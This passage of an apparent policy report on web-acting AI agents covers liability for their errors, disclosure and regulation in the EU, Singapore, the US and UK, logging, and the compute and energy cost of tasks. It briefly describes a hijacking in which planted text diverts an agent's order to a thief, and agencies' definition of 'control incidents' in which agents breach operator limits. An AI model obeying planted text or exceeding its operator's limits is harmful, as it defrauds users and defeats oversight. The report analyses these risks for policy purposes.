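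Developers are better placed to prevent many errors because one correction to a model can protect millions of users. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that losses should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A developer can also spread the cost. In the example of the diverted phones, it could refund every victim by adding three cents to the price of each order, whereas an uninsured victim loses $300.

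Developers could object that they would be paying for users' vague or even dishonest requests. A customer who regretted a purchase, for example, could blame the agent. Logs and mandates would expose many false complaints, and a rule could limit the developer's liability to clear departures from the user's instructions and to known attacks. It is harder to answer the concern that developers might refuse useful but risky tasks, such as filling in benefits forms. If errors on these forms cost more than people would pay for the service, a developer that had to cover them would stop offering it, and some applicants would lose help they badly need.

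At present the law gives users little leverage over developers. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for developers of AI models. Vogel mentions a proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy to hold companies that build or run agents liable under the federal anti-hacking law if their recklessness causes damage. An ordinary mistake on a form would fall well short of recklessness.

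When an agent working for a business's customers makes a mistake, the business should arguably be the first to pay, because it chose the task and earned the fee, and its customers shouldn't have to investigate which company supplied the model. Even a small accountancy firm can test the agent on its own forms, check a sample of filings and stop using a product that fails, although it may be no better able than its customers to examine a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and may have no power to negotiate the contract. Leaving the firm with the whole loss is harder to defend when the fault lay in the model. Courts or legislators could address this by limiting how far developers can cap their liability to small deployers, without making customers wait for their money.

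The remaining option is to share the loss through insurance or common rules. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private rules that would apply to developers, shops, marketplaces and banks. Payment card networks already work somewhat like this. They protect cardholders beyond what the law requires and pay for it with fees charged to shops. The association also argues that legal limits on consumers' losses gave people the confidence to adopt electronic payments after 1978, and agents may need something similar.

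Insurance works best when losses are independent, and agents' losses may not be. A single attack on one popular model could misdirect thousands of orders within hours. Insurers could respond by limiting what they pay per event and charging higher premiums for agents that fail security tests, which would also give developers a reason to improve their agents. Another objection is that companies writing private rules may protect themselves first. Banks have already used their contracts to make customers liable for agents' mistakes, and shops could end up paying for errors they did nothing to cause. Consumer groups would need real influence over the rules, or the law would have to set minimum protections that no contract could remove.

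For consumer payments, the most practical arrangement is probably for the bank to refund customers who complain promptly and honestly, minus a small fixed share, and then recover the money from the developer if the agent ignored its instructions or failed to resist a known attack. Most customers can't afford a dispute over a $300 phone, but the bank and the developer can. This arrangement would need new rules, because banks currently have no general right to recover such losses from developers. It would also do little for benefits and insurance forms, where the harm may be a wrongful finding of fraud, which a refund can't undo. Those applicants mainly need a record of who entered the false figure and a quick way to correct it.

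## Public oversight: what developers disclose and what regulators require

An applicant who wants to show that an agent entered the false income figure needs an explanation more than money. Public accountability is a company's duty to explain an agent's design and actions to outsiders and to show them records, before and after harm occurs. The records are mainly test results and descriptions of safeguards before harm, and logs and incident reports afterwards.

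This duty to disclose is separate from the duty to pay damages. A developer could refund every customer whose phone went to a thief but keep the cause secret, leaving other developers unable to learn from the attack. Even if it published a full account, it could owe the victims nothing, because the law gives them no claim for a purely financial loss. Who can see the records also matters. A regulator may be able to demand documents that the public never sees, while a tenant who disputes a claim may need only the log of their own session.

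### What developers had published by the end of 2025

The most detailed evidence on disclosure comes from the index compiled by Staufer and colleagues. They started with 95 candidates and kept 30 agents that were open to the public, usable without programming skills and suited to general tasks. Each agent also had to attract many searches or come from a large or prominent developer. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, using only what was public on 31 December 2025. They looked at demonstrations but did not test the agents' behaviour.

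Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with about 8% of entries in the other 37 fields. Safety information was missing most often for business agents (66%) and browser agents (60%), and less often for chat products (44%).

Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 agents had frontier levels of autonomy, but only four of those had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. Even that count may be too high, since the index's entry for Claude Code refers to the system card of the underlying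 model, Claude Opus 4.5.

An empty field doesn't prove that a company did nothing. The company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or shown them only to business customers. Staufer and colleagues make this point about the five Chinese agents, only one of which had a published safety framework. One of the eight safety fields lists known incidents, so a blank there may mean that none are known.

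A published document does not prove that an agent is safe, either. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent included some unflattering results, and a competitor could keep similar results private by publishing nothing. The index therefore measures openness and should not be read as a safety ranking.

The researchers wrote to the developers on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections to their entries by 11 January. Only 23% replied, with substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents, so most entries lack the developer's confirmation. Because the deadline came so soon after the holidays, a failure to reply is weak evidence about a company's safety work.

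The selection rules also left out specialised agents and those that companies use only internally, so an agent built solely to file insurance claims would not appear. Muse and Dots were released too late to be included. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that structured requirements may be necessary. Their data strongly support the conclusion about voluntary reporting, at least for prominent agents in 2025. A survey of documents can't show whether compulsory disclosure would make agents safer.

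### Who could explain a wrong answer

Even a company that wants to explain an agent's mistake may lack the records to do so, because different companies often supply the model, build the scaffold and deploy the agent. Staufer and colleagues give three products as examples.

OpenAI supplies the model, the scaffold and the hosted browser for ChatGPT agent. If the agent wrongly entered "burst pipe" on the tenant's form, OpenAI could in principle trace the error from the tenant's request to the final click. The only important part outside its control would be the insurer's website. But nobody else would have a full record to check OpenAI's account against.

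Perplexity's Comet has direct access to the browser it acts in, so the company is well placed to observe what the agent does. Outsiders had much less information. Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet itself.

HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building business agents, divides the work further. A business fills in templates that describe the agent's job, and HubSpot's software runs the workflow and automatically selects an OpenAI model. The business decides whether the agent's actions need approval. They do by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run without approval.

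HubSpot's Breeze mainly works with a company's own databases, but suppose a broker used a similar platform to file insurance claims. If the agent chose "burst pipe" on a form, OpenAI could study the model but wouldn't know what the broker had written in the template. The platform company would have the workflow but couldn't inspect the model. The broker would know whether it had switched off approval, and the insurer would have only the finished form. Each could truthfully report that its part had worked as designed. HubSpot hired an outside firm to look for security weaknesses, but it published neither the method nor the results, and such a test wouldn't normally look for wrong answers on forms.

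Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation that covers only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Experiments by Wu and colleagues support this, since the same model was far easier to attack in some scaffolds than in others, a difference that a regulator would have missed by reading only the model's documentation.

### The European Union's binding rules

The EU's AI Act is binding, but it has no separate category for agents that act on websites. A company's duties under it depend on the company's place in the supply chain and on the agent's purpose.

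Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give companies that build on their models the information those companies need. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. These duties should help a company like HubSpot get information from its model supplier. The public gets much less, because most of the documentation goes to regulators and business customers.

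The strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits. Their developers must manage risks, build in automatic logging and human oversight, register most of these systems in an EU database, and report serious incidents. Deployers must assign competent people to supervise the system and must generally keep its logs for at least six months.

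The tenant's agent would probably not be high-risk. The list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims. It also mainly covers systems that help make decisions about people. These duties would therefore usually apply to an agent that assesses a benefits application for the authority, but not to one that fills it in for the applicant. This is a reasonable way to protect people from officials and employers, but it does not cover false entries made by an applicant's own agent.

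The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance were not ready, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, and EU lawmakers adopted the final text on 29 June 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments are in force. The table lists the new dates and those that did not change.

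| Date | What starts to apply | What it means for web-acting agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Companies that build agents can obtain information about the model |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the AI Office's powers to enforce the model duties | Developers must ensure that people who deal directly with an AI system know it, unless this is obvious |
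| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, after a delay | Could cover a letter that an agent writes, but the position of short form entries is less clear |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | Agents that screen job applicants or assess benefit claims |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | Agents built into products such as medical devices |

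The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system is already in force, but it can be unclear whether an agent is dealing directly with a person. A tenant's agent would be doing so if it opened a live chat with an insurer's employee, but this is much less certain if it submitted a form that the employee read the next day.

Orrick also notes that the amendments expand the AI Office's enforcement role. The Commission's original proposal would have put the office in charge of AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. ChatGPT agent fits that description much better than an agent built on another company's model, so similar products could have different regulators.

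### Singapore's guidance for deployers

Singapore's guidance is far more specific, but it is voluntary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is addressed to organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that these organisations are still legally accountable for what their agents do.

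IMDA treats an agent's range of possible actions separately from its autonomy. An agent that can operate a browser has an unusually wide range, since it can do almost anything a person could do in one. IMDA advises organisations to restrict that range with technical limits as well as instructions in the prompt.

IMDA also recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity, link that identity to a responsible person or department, and record all agent identities in a central register. As a rule, an agent should not have more access than the person who authorises it. An organisation that buys an agent should ask the supplier for features such as logs of the agent's actions. If the supplier can't provide them, the organisation should consider another product or give the agent less sensitive work. This is a practical way to handle split responsibility, provided the customer has enough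 influence over the supplier.

One of IMDA's examples is Dayos, a software company that sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles the safest 60% of requests alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a solution that an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. An insurance broker could sort its forms the same way, letting an agent change a telephone number alone but requiring a person to approve a signed declaration. The example includes no error rates, so readers can't tell how many mistakes this oversight catches.

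### Standards and investigations in the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards but can't force companies to adopt them. In February 2026, it launched a programme to produce voluntary guidelines, support common protocols, and research agent security and identity (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). The work was still under way in late 2026. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series on agent identity, appeared on 27 October. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft set of terms for attacks on AI agents and remedies for those attacks, with comments open until 18 December.

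Guidance on incidents is more developed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for "super intelligence" agents, the agencies' term for highly capable AI agents. Under the three that concern reporting, companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test agents, but they may also apply to deployers.

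The agencies' definition of an incident would leave out many of the mistakes that matter to users of web-acting agents. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, and neither the operator nor an attacker has told it to. The case of the phone sent to a thief would not count, because the thief's planted text directed the agent. The misreading of "flood" would probably not count either, because it breaks no limit. The definition suits the agencies' concern about agents escaping their operators' control, but a reporting system for consumer agents would need a wider one.

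The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information and can ask a court to enforce its demands. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A subpoena is not a finding that a company broke the law, and the documents don't automatically become public. Neither outlet suggested that the inquiry was mainly about agents that act on websites.

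### Consumer law in the United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer laws that apply to businesses whether an employee or an AI agent deals with the customer. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a business has broken these laws and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

This gives deployers a strong reason to test their agents before customers use them, even though no rule specifies which tests to run. It helps the tenant less, because the tenant's own agent made the mistake on the insurer's website. The developer still has duties towards the tenant as its customer, and it could break the law by advertising, without good evidence, that an agent can file claims reliably.

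### Are the main proposals worth their cost?

#### Activity logs

A useful log of the tenant's claim would contain the original request, the pages the agent received, each action it took and each approval the tenant gave.

Storage cost is a weak objection to keeping logs. If a 20-step form produced 20 screenshots of 200 kilobytes each, the log would take up about four megabytes. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing it for six months would cost about a twentieth of a cent. Reviewing the logs is more expensive. IMDA observes that agents' logs are so large that organisations struggle to extract anything useful from them, especially in real time. Companies could reduce the work by checking high-risk actions first and reading the rest only after a complaint.

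Privacy is a more serious problem. The screenshots would contain the tenant's address and policy number, and those from a health insurance form could contain a diagnosis. A large collection of such logs would be valuable to thieves, and the developer would be tempted to use it for other purposes. IMDA recommends that nobody be able to delete the records of an agent's failures, but it warns that systems with several agents are more likely to log sensitive data by accident.

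As a compromise, a company could keep a permanent record of the actions and approvals, but encrypt the screenshots and typed answers, give the user a copy of them, and delete its own copy after a fixed period. That period can't be very short, because the median delay in the incidents Vogel cites was 70 days. A company that deleted its copy after 30 days would have lost the evidence in more than half of those cases. The EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems seems a more sensible starting point.

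#### Incident reports

Incident reports matter most for errors that are too rare for any one deployer to notice. Suppose an agent misreads a certain box on one form in 10,000. An accountancy firm that files 400 forms a year would see the error about once every 25 years and would probably put it down to chance. A developer whose agent filled in a million such forms would learn of about 100 cases if its customers reported them.

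Deployers should report errors to the developer, and the developer should report patterns in these errors to a regulator. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would not cover many of these patterns, because it is aimed at harm such as death, serious damage to property or violations of fundamental rights. A wrong tax penalty of $200 would not qualify, even if it happened to hundreds of companies. A threshold based on the number of people affected would cover more of these cases.

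Companies could object that incident reports would help attackers find their weaknesses and would make the companies that search hardest for problems look bad. A regulator could address much of the first concern by accepting confidential reports and publishing a summary once the developer has fixed the fault. The second is harder to address because the public may well assume that the company with the most reports has the worst agent, though publishing the number of tasks alongside the number of incidents would help.

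#### Registration

A company can keep an internal register of its agents with little effort, and managers can use it to see which agents are running and who is responsible for them. A public register of agent products, or of agents that companies use for sensitive decisions, would also be manageable, and the EU database will cover some of these. A regulator or an injured person could use a public register to find somebody to contact, but it wouldn't show whether the agent worked well.

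Registering every agent would be much harder to justify. People can run open-source agents on their own computers, and many would never register them. Those who did would be telling the government that they use agents, and perhaps for what purpose. Registering the product and the business that deploys it provides most of the benefit without naming private users.

#### Agent-specific system cards

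A system card for the whole agent would fill the largest gap that Staufer and colleagues found. To be useful, it would have to identify the model and scaffold versions, state how many cases each test included, and give results with the product's safeguards on. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent omitted some of this information, including the number of cases.

Small developers may not be able to afford the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run. But a company that builds only the scaffold could rely on the model developer's tests for general risks and test what it has added, such as how the agent asks for approval or handles planted text. Since all developers change their products often, they could repeat only the tests whose results an update is likely to change. Developers can also publish how often attacks succeed without publishing the attacks.

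A more basic weakness is that developers choose their own tests and can leave out those with embarrassing results. Staufer and colleagues call such selective reporting a weaker form of "safety-washing". Outside testers would be more credible but would add to the cost. Since most agents share a few underlying models, testers could examine those models in depth and then run shorter tests on each agent built with them. They would do best to start with agents that sign declarations or handle money for many people.

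## Compute per task: how much processing and energy a web task takes

A web task needs far more processing than a chat reply, and logs, monitors and outside tests add to it. A chatbot can usually explain how to claim for a flooded kitchen with one call to the model, but an agent that files the claim calls the model at every step. Each call usually includes the earlier pages as well as the new one, because the model keeps no memory between calls.

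The agent may also repeat a failed step or start a page over. Other models may check its work, and each check requires additional inference. OpenAI, for example, uses classifiers to look for unauthorised behaviour in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose every call includes p tokens of fixed instructions, and each step adds s tokens for the new page and the latest action. If the scaffold resends the full history, the model reads p + ks tokens at step k. Over n steps, this adds up to

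total input tokens = np + sn(n + 1)/2

If the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each page adds 1,500, a 20-step form requires 355,000 input tokens, of which only 40,000 are instructions. A 40-step form requires 1.31 million, or 3.7 times as many, because the model processes the earlier pages again at every step. It processes the first page 40 times, the second 39 times, and so on.

The result also depends heavily on how the agent reads a page. If it used accessibility trees like those of Enomoto and colleagues, at about 6,700 tokens per step, the 20-step form would require 1.45 million input tokens.

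At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, the 355,000 tokens would cost $3.55 and the 1.31 million would cost $13.10, before any discount for repeated text. Output tokens cost $50 per million, but an agent may write very few of them. Writing 100 tokens at each of 20 steps would add 10 cents. For a chat with the same instructions and a 500-token question, the input would cost 2.5 cents.

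### Reading less

#### Caching

A developer's servers can store the results of processing text and reuse them when the same text is sent again. In the 20-step example, only 32,000 of the 355,000 tokens are new. If repeated tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input cost would fall from $3.55 to about $0.64. OpenAI charges separate rates for storing and reusing text, and the discount varies between developers.

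The energy saving is harder to determine. The model still has to read the stored history each time it generates a token. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), an open database of published estimates of AI's energy use, relies on just two analyses for cached tokens.

#### Trimming the history

A scaffold can also discard old pages. If it kept only the latest five steps, the 20-step form would require 175,000 tokens and the 40-step form 365,000, so the total would grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the speed and cost of computer-use agents, describes a scaffold for the Kimi K3 model that keeps the current screenshot and two earlier ones and reduces older steps to text.

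Trimming the agent's input can remove information it needs, such as a date in the tenant's policy document. It can also prevent the reuse of cached results, which normally requires the beginning of the input to stay the same. Discarding ten screenshots at once, as Aggarwal and Welleck's scaffold does, disrupts the cache less often than discarding one at every step.

#### Doing several things per call

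In the formula, n is the number of times the model runs, which can be much smaller than the number of clicks. On OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting averaged 19 actions in about six batches. With six calls instead of 20, the example would use 43,500 tokens instead of 355,000, if each batch still added 1,500.

Aggarwal and colleagues tested the effect of batching by making GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, take one action at a time. Its score stayed at 91.6%, but the average task took 183 seconds instead of 127. On the insurance form, an agent could enter the tenant's name, address and policy number in one batch, but it would have to stop and look at the list of causes before choosing one.

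#### Avoiding the screen

An agent that calls a site's programming interface skips many of the steps in a task, and in Steiner and colleagues' simulated shops this approach cut the tokens used per task by about two-fifths.

Toles and colleagues found a much larger difference on printable forms. Claude Computer Use, working in a photo editor, took 28 minutes per 100 fields. Claude 4 took about 20 seconds when it only had to name each field and a small additional model found the position. Claude Computer Use cost more than 100 times as much and was no more accurate. Photo editors are poorly suited to filling in forms, so the gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary web page.

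### Paying for failed attempts

Most published costs are averages per attempt. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability q, and the user keeps trying until one works, then on average

cost per completed task = c / q

If each attempt costs $2, a completed task costs an average of $2.50 at an 80% success rate and $10 at a 20% success rate. These averages hold if the user notices each failure and every attempt has the same chance of success.

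The second assumption can be badly wrong. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, five times on the same 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully completed 42 tasks every time, two tasks four times, and the other six never. Attempting every task five times would therefore have used five times as much compute and raised the completion rate only from 87.2% to 88.0%. For tasks like those six, it would be better to try another agent or do the work by hand.

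Gill and colleagues paid $1,700 to run GPT-5.5 in two configurations on their 110 research and document tasks, or about $7.70 per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $2,200, or $10 per attempt. Neither model fully completed any of the tasks. Comet completed three on a $200 subscription, but the flat fee is a poor guide to how much processing it used, and Comet does not show users how many tokens it consumes.

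### Energy measurements for open agents

Krupp, Geißler and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Sustainable Web Agents*, measured the electricity web agents use. They chose five agents whose models anyone can download and ran them on eight types of GPU, the chips that do most AI processing. They repeated each run five times and recorded the energy used by the chips, but not the rest of the server or its cooling.

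The tasks came from *Mind2Web* (2023), a benchmark built from recorded pages of real websites. It has 2,350 tasks, with 1,009 for training and 1,341 split across three test sets. Krupp and colleagues added up the energy used on the test sets. The table gives their results for the H100-NVL, the most efficient chip on average. The energy per task is the total divided by 1,341. A watt-hour (Wh) runs a 10-watt bulb for six minutes, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is 1,000 Wh.

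| Agent | Total energy | Energy per task | Steps correct | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWebGLM | 0.33 kWh | 0.25 Wh | 53.5% | 57 minutes |
| MultiUI | 0.82 kWh | 0.61 Wh | 34.7% | 130 minutes |
| MindAct | 1.22 kWh | 0.91 Wh | 43.5% | 296 minutes |
| Synapse | 1.74 kWh | 1.30 Wh | 21.7% | 356 minutes |
| Synatra | 3.31 kWh | 2.47 Wh | 15.9% | 426 minutes |

AutoWebGLM used a tenth of Synatra's energy and was also the most accurate. Krupp and colleagues took the accuracy figures from earlier publications on each agent, so they did not measure accuracy and energy in the same runs. Still, the result is good evidence that an agent doesn't have to use more energy to be more accurate.

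AutoWebGLM saved energy by shortening each page before the model read it. It used about ten times as much energy per token as Synatra, but processed only 0.4 million tokens, compared with Synatra's 39 million. A ranking by energy per token would therefore put the most efficient agent last. The exact token ratio may be unreliable, because AutoWebGLM's total comes to only about 40 tokens per action, which seems too few to describe a web page.

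Energy use also depended on the chip. Synatra used 2.6 times as much energy on an RTX A6000, a workstation chip, as on the H100-NVL, for a total of 8.72 kWh on the A6000.

#### Estimating what nobody can measure

Outsiders can't measure the energy of a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Krupp and colleagues instead estimated it for LASER, an agent built on GPT-4:

1. Leaked information suggested that GPT-4 uses about 222 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, for each token it processes.
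2. Processing a token takes about two calculations per parameter, or 444 billion.
3. An H100 chip can perform up to 2,000 trillion calculations a second, so it needs about 0.00022 seconds per token.
4. At about one kilowatt per chip, including a share of the server and cooling, this comes to 0.0000617 Wh per token.
5. The average Mind2Web page has 93,778 tokens, so each action takes 5.78 Wh.

At an average of 7.3 actions, a task would take about 42 Wh with LASER, some 17 times the figure measured for Synatra. Krupp and colleagues call this estimate conservative because they assumed the chip always runs at its top speed. But they also had to guess that LASER reads the whole page, which looks doubtful because the versions of GPT-4 available when LASER appeared in September 2023 accepted at most about 32,000 tokens at once.

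They checked their general estimation method on MindAct, whose energy use they could also measure. They estimated 8.5 kWh for the benchmark, seven times the measured 1.22 kWh, but the two totals appear to cover different numbers of tasks. The estimate multiplies the energy per task by all 2,350 tasks, while the measurement adds up the test sets, which contain 1,341. Per task, the estimate is 3.6 Wh and the measurement 0.91 Wh, so the method overestimated energy use about fourfold.

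Krupp and colleagues blame the discrepancy on their generous assumptions about how much text MindAct reads. The token counts support this explanation, since they assumed about 124,000 tokens per action but their measurements imply about 32,000. A similar error could easily affect the LASER estimate too.

These results are weak evidence about the products people use now. The five measured agents run on models with at most about eight billion parameters, and GPT-4 dates from 2023. Agents working on recorded pages also don't have to wait for a site to load or recover from an unexpected pop-up. Krupp and colleagues could not estimate how much energy Operator or Project Mariner uses, because their developers had not published enough about how the agents worked.

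### Time and price in 2026

Evidence on newer agents is much better for time and price than for energy. Aggarwal and colleagues tested 56 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning setting on 50 OSWorld tasks, and 21 combinations on 52 of the longer tasks from OSWorld 2.0. They ran them all on identical virtual machines and included failed attempts in the averages. The scores in the table give partial credit, and the prices cover only the model.

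| Model and reasoning setting | OSWorld: score | Time | Price | OSWorld 2.0: score | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 89.6% | 101 s | $0.64 | 75.0% | 15 min | $7.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | 68.2% | 15 min | $6.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 34 min | $2.92 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 23 min | $1.88 |
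| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 52.1% | 23 min | $10.01 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 61.6% | 264 s | $0.08 | 34.0% | 25 min | $0.39 |
| Kimi K3, max | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 28.5% | 80 min | $5.63 |

Several agents are now fast and cheap on short tasks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 can be slightly quicker than people, who took about 112 seconds on the original OSWorld tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash did as well as GPT-6 Astra for about a fifth of the price.

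Long tasks cost much more. At these prices, four OSWorld 2.0 tasks with GPT-6 Astra would cost more than a $20 monthly subscription. Running these tasks presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges other companies, but the comparison helps explain why developers limit how much work subscribers can give an agent.

OpenAI reports longer times. In what it calls latency simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Aggarwal and colleagues measured 15 minutes for GPT-6 Astra at a similar score. OpenAI used a different selection of tasks, and its scaffold and settings may also have differed. Both sets of figures are below the median time for a skilled person, but a time per task is hard to interpret without the test conditions.

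#### Why thinking less can cost more

Lowering the reasoning setting made Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, more expensive to run on OSWorld tasks, even though it produced fewer output tokens. The average task cost $1.40 and took 492 seconds at the low setting, compared with $0.59 and 268 seconds at medium. The model wrote an average of 1,598 tokens per task at low and 4,125 at medium, but at low it kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as entering spreadsheet text through key combinations, and so needed 56 model calls instead of 33. As the token formula shows, each wasted step raises the cost of later steps by adding to the history they have to read.

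Too much reasoning is also wasteful. Raising Gemini 3.8 Flash's reasoning setting from medium to high on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks improved its score by 0.2 points but increased the time by 49% and the price by 72%. The best setting varies with the task, so a business would have to test a few settings on its own forms.

A faster computer doesn't necessarily make an agent faster or cheaper to run. Aggarwal and colleagues cut the time GPT-6 Astra spent waiting for the computer from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3 seconds, not counting pauses the agent requested. The average task still took ten seconds longer, and its cost rose from $0.53 to $0.91. The agent sometimes received a screenshot before a window had opened and had to ask for another.

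The newest models use fewer output tokens per task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 used about 37,000, the fewest of the leading agents. Aggarwal and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on about half of the same tasks, where it used between 10,000 and 18,000 and scored much higher.

### Compared with a chat prompt

According to Bahi, Google measured the energy of a median text prompt in its Gemini app at 0.24 Wh. That figure covers the AI chips, the rest of the server, idle machines held in reserve, and cooling. Counting only the active chips gives 0.10 Wh. OpenAI's chief executive gave a similar figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain how the company calculated it.

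Comparing these with the agents that Krupp and colleagues measured requires adding the energy used by the rest of the data centre. Bahi does this by multiplying chip-only figures by 1.72, a ratio taken from Google's measurements. On that basis, AutoWebGLM used about 0.4 Wh per task, roughly twice as much as the median Gemini prompt, and Synatra used about 4.2 Wh, roughly 18 times as much. Today's agents run on far larger models, so they probably use much more energy per task.

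Nobody seems to have published a measurement of a commercial web-acting agent's energy use per task. The nearest figure in Bahi's database is 150 Wh for a coding agent's task, over 600 times Google's figure for a prompt. The 150 Wh figure is based on a few analysts' calculations from token counts, and writing software can take far longer than filling in a form.

Bahi's reference value for a chat about a document of around 10,000 tokens is 2.9 Wh. At that rate, an agent that made 20 calls to fill in a form would use roughly 58 Wh, about 240 times as much as the median Gemini prompt. Calls in the 20-step example are longer, averaging nearly 18,000 tokens, but caching would avoid most of the repeated processing and batching would reduce the number of calls, so the true figure could be several times lower. Krupp and colleagues recommend that developers publish the energy their models use per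 token and the number of tokens their agents use on a standard benchmark. Multiplying the two would give a far better estimate.

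## Total compute demand: what follows for energy, capacity and regulation

Even at 58 Wh, filing the tenant's claim would use about as much electricity as a 10-watt bulb does in six hours. The effect on power grids and data centres depends on how many such tasks people give to agents.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, expects the number to grow quickly. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, argues that companies' investment plans imply "surging growth in new modes, like AI agents". That is indirect evidence, because companies can build more than they turn out to need. The case that agents will greatly increase the demand for compute rests on four premises:

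1. An agent's task uses much more compute than a chat reply.
2. Many people and companies will delegate tasks to agents.
3. Many tasks will run unattended, so people's time won't limit how many there are.
4. Improvements in efficiency won't cancel out this growth.

### How strong is each premise?

The difference in compute per task is well supported. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026) estimates that a medium-sized open model uses 0.05 Wh of chip energy to generate a simple text and about 50 Wh for an agentic task with reasoning mode on. Part of that thousandfold difference comes from the reasoning, which a chatbot can use too. But the estimate assumes only four to six model calls per task, and the tenant's form could take twenty, so filling it in could use more energy than the estimate suggests.

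People are quickly delegating more software work to agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI* reports that Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Fewer than 1% of OpenAI's individual users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, yet it produced 16.5% of all individual users' output tokens. Among organisational users, 17.3% had used it, and it produced 63.3% of the tokens. A small group can therefore account for much of the demand. The evidence of growth is weaker for agents that act on websites. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users within months, and Muse's 10 million accounts don't show how many tasks people give it.

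Chatbot use is limited by how much people can read. Kauf calculates that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. An agent that checks prices overnight does not have to wait for someone to read its output. More than 10% of Codex users already run three or more agents at once at some point each week. Web tasks that need the user's approval are still limited by the user's time, so a rule requiring approval before orders and declarations would also slow the growth in compute demand.

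The energy an AI task needs has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to Spencer and Singh, and Google reported a 33-fold fall for its median text prompt in the year to May 2025. A tenfold fall in energy per task offsets a tenfold increase in the number of tasks. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, so efficiency did not keep up with the growth of AI as a whole. That total includes training and video generation, so it doesn't show that agents caused the increase.

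### Could cheaper tasks reduce the total?

Web tasks will probably need less compute in future, because a smaller model, a shortened page or a direct interface can each reduce the work a task takes. Inference also becomes more efficient as software and chips improve. Spencer and Singh estimate that the performance per watt of leading AI chips rises by 30% to 40% a year.

The usual reply is the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient increases its total use because people want more of it at the lower price. Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds. If the price falls in step with the compute per task, c, and demand has a constant price elasticity ε, then

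total compute ∝ c^(1 − ε)

If the compute per task halves and the elasticity is 0.5, people delegate 41% more tasks and total compute falls by 29%. With an elasticity of 1.5, they delegate 183% more and total compute rises by 41%. The paradox, in which total compute rises even though each task needs less, occurs only if the elasticity is greater than 1.

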